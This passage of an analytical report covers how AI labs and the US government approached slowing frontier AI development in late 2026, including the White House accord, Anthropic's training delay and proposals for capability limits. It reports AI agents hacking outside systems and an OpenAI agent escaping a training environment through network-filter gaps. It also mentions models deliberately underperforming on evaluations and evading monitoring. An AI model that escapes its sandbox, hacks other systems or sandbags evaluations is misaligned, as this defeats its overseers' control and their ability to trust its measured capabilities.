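Altman replied to the challenge more directly on 14 September. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down* that Altman welcomed national safety rules but saw no need to wait for them, or for an exemption from competition law, before starting work. Altman said OpenAI now wrote a safety case (a structured argument that an activity is safe enough) before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly.

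This went further than most earlier commitments, which had focused on releases, and it accepted part of what Sacks had demanded. A safety case can delay a training run if the evidence is poor. But unless an outsider has to approve it, the lab decides whether the argument is good enough, and a lab under pressure from rivals may accept a weak one. Altman also wrote, as Amodei had, that pacing did not mean stopping.

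### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies' signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

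The accord says that companies which train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. Companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
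3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord mentions that these measures might eventually become law, but it was not legally binding and set no penalties for companies that ignored it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

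None of the four layers limits how fast a company can improve its models, so a lab could follow all of them while training at full speed, provided that its controls worked. The outside auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators, but the accord does not require ongoing, employee-like access. The accord also omits his proposed limits on the rate of progress, so an auditor would have no agreed pace to check.

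The accord attracted more companies than the call on 12 September. Meta and Nvidia both signed, although Zuckerberg had opposed the tone of the safety debate in July and Nvidia earns more when labs buy more chips. They could sign because the accord required them to give up very little. A slowdown would have required them to give up much more, so the wider participation is not evidence that all six companies would have joined one.

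The signatories drew different conclusions from the deal. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks, who had wanted voluntary action all along, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

OpenAI launched new products the same day, including a personal assistant, and was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. While Altman was giving his launch speech, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Under the accord, an independent board committee should hear about such problems. But the committee would answer to the same company, and the accord does not require it to warn rivals, who would need that information to decide whether to slow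 down too.

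## Anthropic's training delay of November 2026 and the replies to it

On 30 November, two months after the White House accord, Amodei announced in a second essay that Anthropic was slowing part of its work, and he proposed a law to slow the whole industry. Anthropic had released the highest-scoring public model three weeks earlier, so its announcement was close to the case in Corsetti and colleagues' model where a large player moves first and in public. OpenAI published its own proposal within hours.

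### What Anthropic announced

Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei wrote that the delay would last "at least six weeks, from November to January". Its main purposes were to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

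Anthropic also adopted a waiting period as an experiment. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of both companies' plans, says the wait doesn't apply to safety research, so a new model could start work on alignment or cybersecurity at once. The wait is meant to prevent the fastest form of recursive self-improvement, in which each model starts improving its successor as soon as its own training ends.

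Finally, Amodei proposed a law that would require every frontier company to observe a similar wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. It would also require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability levels until their safeguards were good enough.

Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". In an interview reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026), he compared pacing to speeding up from 60 miles an hour to 90 in a car that could do 200.

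### What the steps cost Anthropic

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. The leading lab was about two and a half to four months ahead in November, so a six-week delay to its next release would use up between a third and just over half of that lead.

The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in this model the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic did not stop its research, and what its researchers learn during the six weeks can improve the model they train afterwards. Anthropic could therefore lose customers without giving the world much more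 time.

The 14-day wait looks smaller but would recur with every new frontier model. Its cost depends on how much the new model speeds up research, because the lab can keep using the old one in the meantime. If the new model makes research m times as fast, a wait of w days sets the lab back by

w(1 − 1/m) days.

| Length of wait | Time lost if research would be 20% faster | Time lost if research would be twice as fast |
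|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.3 days | 7 days |
| 60 days | 10 days | 30 days |
| 90 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The wait therefore slows progress only a little while AI contributes modestly to research, and more as self-improvement speeds up, which is when Amodei most wants to slow it. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. For the legal wait, Lifland generously assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

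Anthropic gave up little by proposing the law, which would bind the company only if Congress passed it and would then bind its American rivals too. David Sacks attacked its scope. According to InfoQ, he said that sample legislation Anthropic had circulated in Congress covered any model trained with 10^25 computing operations, about 1% of what the most advanced models now use, and could burden a start-up that merely adapted an open model. Anthropic's June proposal also required a developer to have large revenues or research spending, which would exempt most start-ups if the draft kept that condition. But Sacks was right that the computing threshold alone no longer identifies the leading labs.

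Anthropic's other changes may have been a bigger sacrifice than the delay. InfoQ reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work, and planned to move more than 100 others. It had also held back some public releases until it improved its filters against misuse.

Investors did not seem to see this as a great sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the day the essay was published. If restraint makes a company more valuable, even a lab that wanted to race might choose it, so rivals could learn little about a lab's intentions from its restraint.

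However, the share price is poor evidence of what the delay cost. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), the prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already disclosed a delay of more than a month and warned that safety measures could slow the company relative to its competitors. Investors could therefore have taken most of the cost into account at least 11 days before the essay. The price was also already volatile, having opened at about $111 on 19 November and fallen below the $83 offer price the following week. Investors may also have welcomed the essay because the proposed law would slow Anthropic's rivals too.

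### Whether anyone could check

Nobody outside a lab can normally see when it starts pretraining. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one generation of models and moved on to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. In that case the delay would reveal almost nothing about its willingness to slow down. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public deception.

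The prospectus is better evidence than the essay or the threat of a whistleblower, because investors can sue a company over false statements in a prospectus. It supports Amodei's claim that a delay happened and that security was a reason for it. It can't show when Anthropic would have started training if security had not been a concern.

Outsiders would find it even harder to check the 14-day wait, because they would need to know when training finished and what employees then used the model for. Anthropic also decides which models count as advancing the frontier and which research counts as safety work. A better method for supervising AI agents, for example, might make them both safer and more useful. An embedded evaluator with access to the company's internal records could settle many of these questions, which a rival could not do from a press release.

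| Step | Main cost to Anthropic | Best available check |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay | Part of its lead over rivals | The prospectus, and evaluators with access to training records |
| 14-day wait | Slower research after each new model | Evaluators with access to records of internal use |
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | None until it becomes law | A regulator, if Congress creates or appoints one |

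### OpenAI's proposal for evolving limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen if a lab broke it.

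OpenAI had been preparing its position before Amodei's essay appeared. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a way to measure capability. The two companies published their proposals on the same day, but Anthropic's is very unlikely to have inspired OpenAI's.

Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. Models read text in tokens and give each possible next token a probability. If the n tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

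log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ)/n,

and perplexity is e raised to that power. Suppose a model gives the next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. Its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, and its log-perplexity is about 1.39. A better model that gives both tokens a probability of 0.5 has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Researchers also call log-perplexity pretraining loss, and lower is better.

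OpenAI tests its models on its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), a German explanation of the proposal. The models' log-perplexity on this code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later models scored below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, 0.99 is a perplexity of about 2.7 and 0.8 is about 2.2.

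Such small differences can matter a lot. InfoQ reports that a model with a score of about 0.76 began to solve one long-standing open problem after another when OpenAI used it for mathematical research. Pachocki expected similar breakthroughs in pretraining research as early as 2027, which could suddenly accelerate AI progress. Under his plan, each lab would promise not to go below an agreed score until it reached a particular safety milestone, such as a better way to monitor models than reading their written reasoning.

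The labs would first need a common test. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that scores depend on the training data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so figures from different companies aren't directly comparable. Rivals also can't test their models on OpenAI's private code. An independent body could keep a secret set of texts and score every lab's models on it, but OpenAI did not propose this.

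### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's pretraining loss over time and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss was not enough to base a limit on. Kaplan had co-written an influential 2020 paper on how predictably loss falls as models grow.

His first objection is that loss does not capture reinforcement learning, the second main stage of training. His examples, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), use Anthropic's own overall capability score.

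| OpenAI models compared | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower (better) for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Mowshowitz also observes that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 had hardly improved on GPT-4's perplexity almost three years later, so a limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. He adds that OpenAI used only a small amount of unseen text and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is partly an artefact of measurement.

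Kaplan also thinks a limit would be easy to evade. A lab could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. If a limit covered only pretraining, labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce unwanted behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for models to practise on, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

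In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among reasoning models anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as the overall capability of the best models, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. If the leading labs' models behave similarly, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown would be smaller if labs moved more of their effort into training that the cap didn't cover.

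Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: what a model can do after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the dangers themselves, but labs can measure them only once a model is at least partly trained, and a lab could deliberately make a model perform badly. The two scientists disagree less than their headlines make it seem, because Pachocki had also suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

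Loss figures are useful to competitors, but Anthropic published its own 12 days after OpenAI did. Kaplan described this as "responding in kind", and it is the clearest example in the exchange of one lab matching another's action. The disclosures made both labs easier to monitor but did not slow either of them down.

### What the other labs did

OpenAI had already slowed down for a different reason. On 20 September, one of its AI agents escaped a closed training environment through a gap in its network filters and contacted a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models for the second time in three months. It also abandoned the training run involved and planned to start a new one with stronger alignment measures. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that security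 improvements made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient.

Altman and Brockman later wrote that this pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Abandoning a run is expensive, but OpenAI was dealing with a failure of its own, so the pause is weaker evidence of whether it would slow down without one. The pause also came two months before Anthropic's announcement, so it can't have been a reply. If anything, it may have influenced Anthropic, since a six-week delay was easier after its closest rival had lost time.

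The table separates what each developer said from what it did, as of 5 December.

| Developer | What it said about pacing | What it did about its own speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Called for a legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Delayed pretraining and adopted a 14-day wait |
| OpenAI | Called for shared, evolving limits | Paused training in August and September after its own incidents, but announced no waiting period |
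| Google | Supported the direction in September and signed the accord | No publicly reported delay or waiting period |
| Meta | Signed the accord | No publicly reported delay or waiting period |
| SpaceXAI | Musk endorsed Amodei's first essay, and the company signed the accord | No publicly reported delay or waiting period |
| Chinese developers | No prominent reply | No publicly reported delay or waiting period |

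Five days is too short to judge the response. Anthropic had delayed its training before most people heard about it, and a rival could be doing the same. But a secret delay can't reassure anyone, and the other labs had little reason to hide one when they could have claimed credit for it.

### Embedded evaluators in practice

Anthropic had made more progress on its September promise to embed outside evaluators, who had started work by 30 November. InfoQ reports that they could examine the company's safety practices and risk controls much as employees could, and that Anthropic planned to add evaluators with other kinds of expertise.

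Evaluators' freedom to publish matters as much as their access. METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but Anthropic removed some of the evidence from the version released in November. The removal is understandable because the details could help competitors, and evaluators could confirm a lab's pace without publishing them.

Altman had said in September that OpenAI would use embedded evaluators too. An OpenAI document of 18 November, described by InfoQ, mentions outside testing of its most advanced models before public release. Such testing is useful but narrower, because a tester who arrives shortly before a release can't tell rivals whether a paused training run has secretly restarted. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI endorsed independent assessment by signing the accord, but by early December there was no public sign that any of them had given outsiders ongoing, employee-like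 access.

### Why competition law favours acting alone

American labs that agree to slow down together could violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to train less or release later restricts what the companies sell. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety, holding that competitors can't justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

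The law lets a company slow down by itself, even if others then choose to do the same. Anthropic's delay was therefore much safer legally than a pact would have been. Pachocki's plan also has each lab adopt the limits individually, but rivals that discussed the limits and then announced identical ones might still have to convince a court that they had not made an agreement.

This makes it harder for labs to make conditional promises, which would help most. "We will slow down if you do" is the natural solution to a coordination problem, but it looks more like an agreement between competitors than "we are slowing down" does. The law thus pushes labs to go first without any assurance that others will follow.

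Congress could remove the obstacle with an antitrust exemption, an idea Sacks had attacked in September as permission to form a cartel. It has made limited allowances before, such as a 1984 law that reduced the damages companies could face over joint research projects they registered with the government. An exemption for AI could cover safety tests and limits on the pace of development while leaving agreements on prices or customers illegal, and a regulator could supervise the discussions. Amodei's proposed waiting period would avoid much of the problem because the law would require it, so companies wouldn't need to agree on it with one another.

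### China and the limits of the American lead

Neither an exemption nor an American law would bind developers in China. Amodei thinks the American lead is usually 6 to 12 months at most, and a six-week delay would use up roughly an eighth to a quarter of that. By Lifland's estimates, a legal wait of 60 to 90 days could eventually use up three and a half to five months, which is most of a six-month lead.

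Amodei wants to extend the United States' lead over China as well as use it. He would combine domestic rules with tighter export limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, and measures to stop Chinese developers from copying American models. The training delay also helped protect the lead, because a thief who stole the weights of Anthropic's best model could quickly erase much of it. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to hold China back and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

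Lifland thinks this approach greatly underestimates the time needed to make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, longer than any plausible American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China's government that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

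If China's government already wants to avoid an uncontrolled race but doubts that the United States would ever give up an advantage, a US pause could change its mind, because the United States would be giving one up. If it didn't, the United States could limit its losses by resuming development. But if Chinese leaders mainly want to catch up, or think the danger is exaggerated, a pause would help them catch up. Nothing published about Chinese developers' response to Anthropic's delay shows which is true.

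Anthropic's delay is also a weak test of the idea. It came from one company rather than a government, left research running and was partly a defence against theft. Its chief executive was asking for stricter export controls in the same essay, so Chinese officials could reasonably have seen the delay as preparation for competition. A national pause would be a clearer signal, although China would still need a way to confirm that American data centres had stopped training new models. The two governments had at least begun to build a channel for such discussions, with the White House taking steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.
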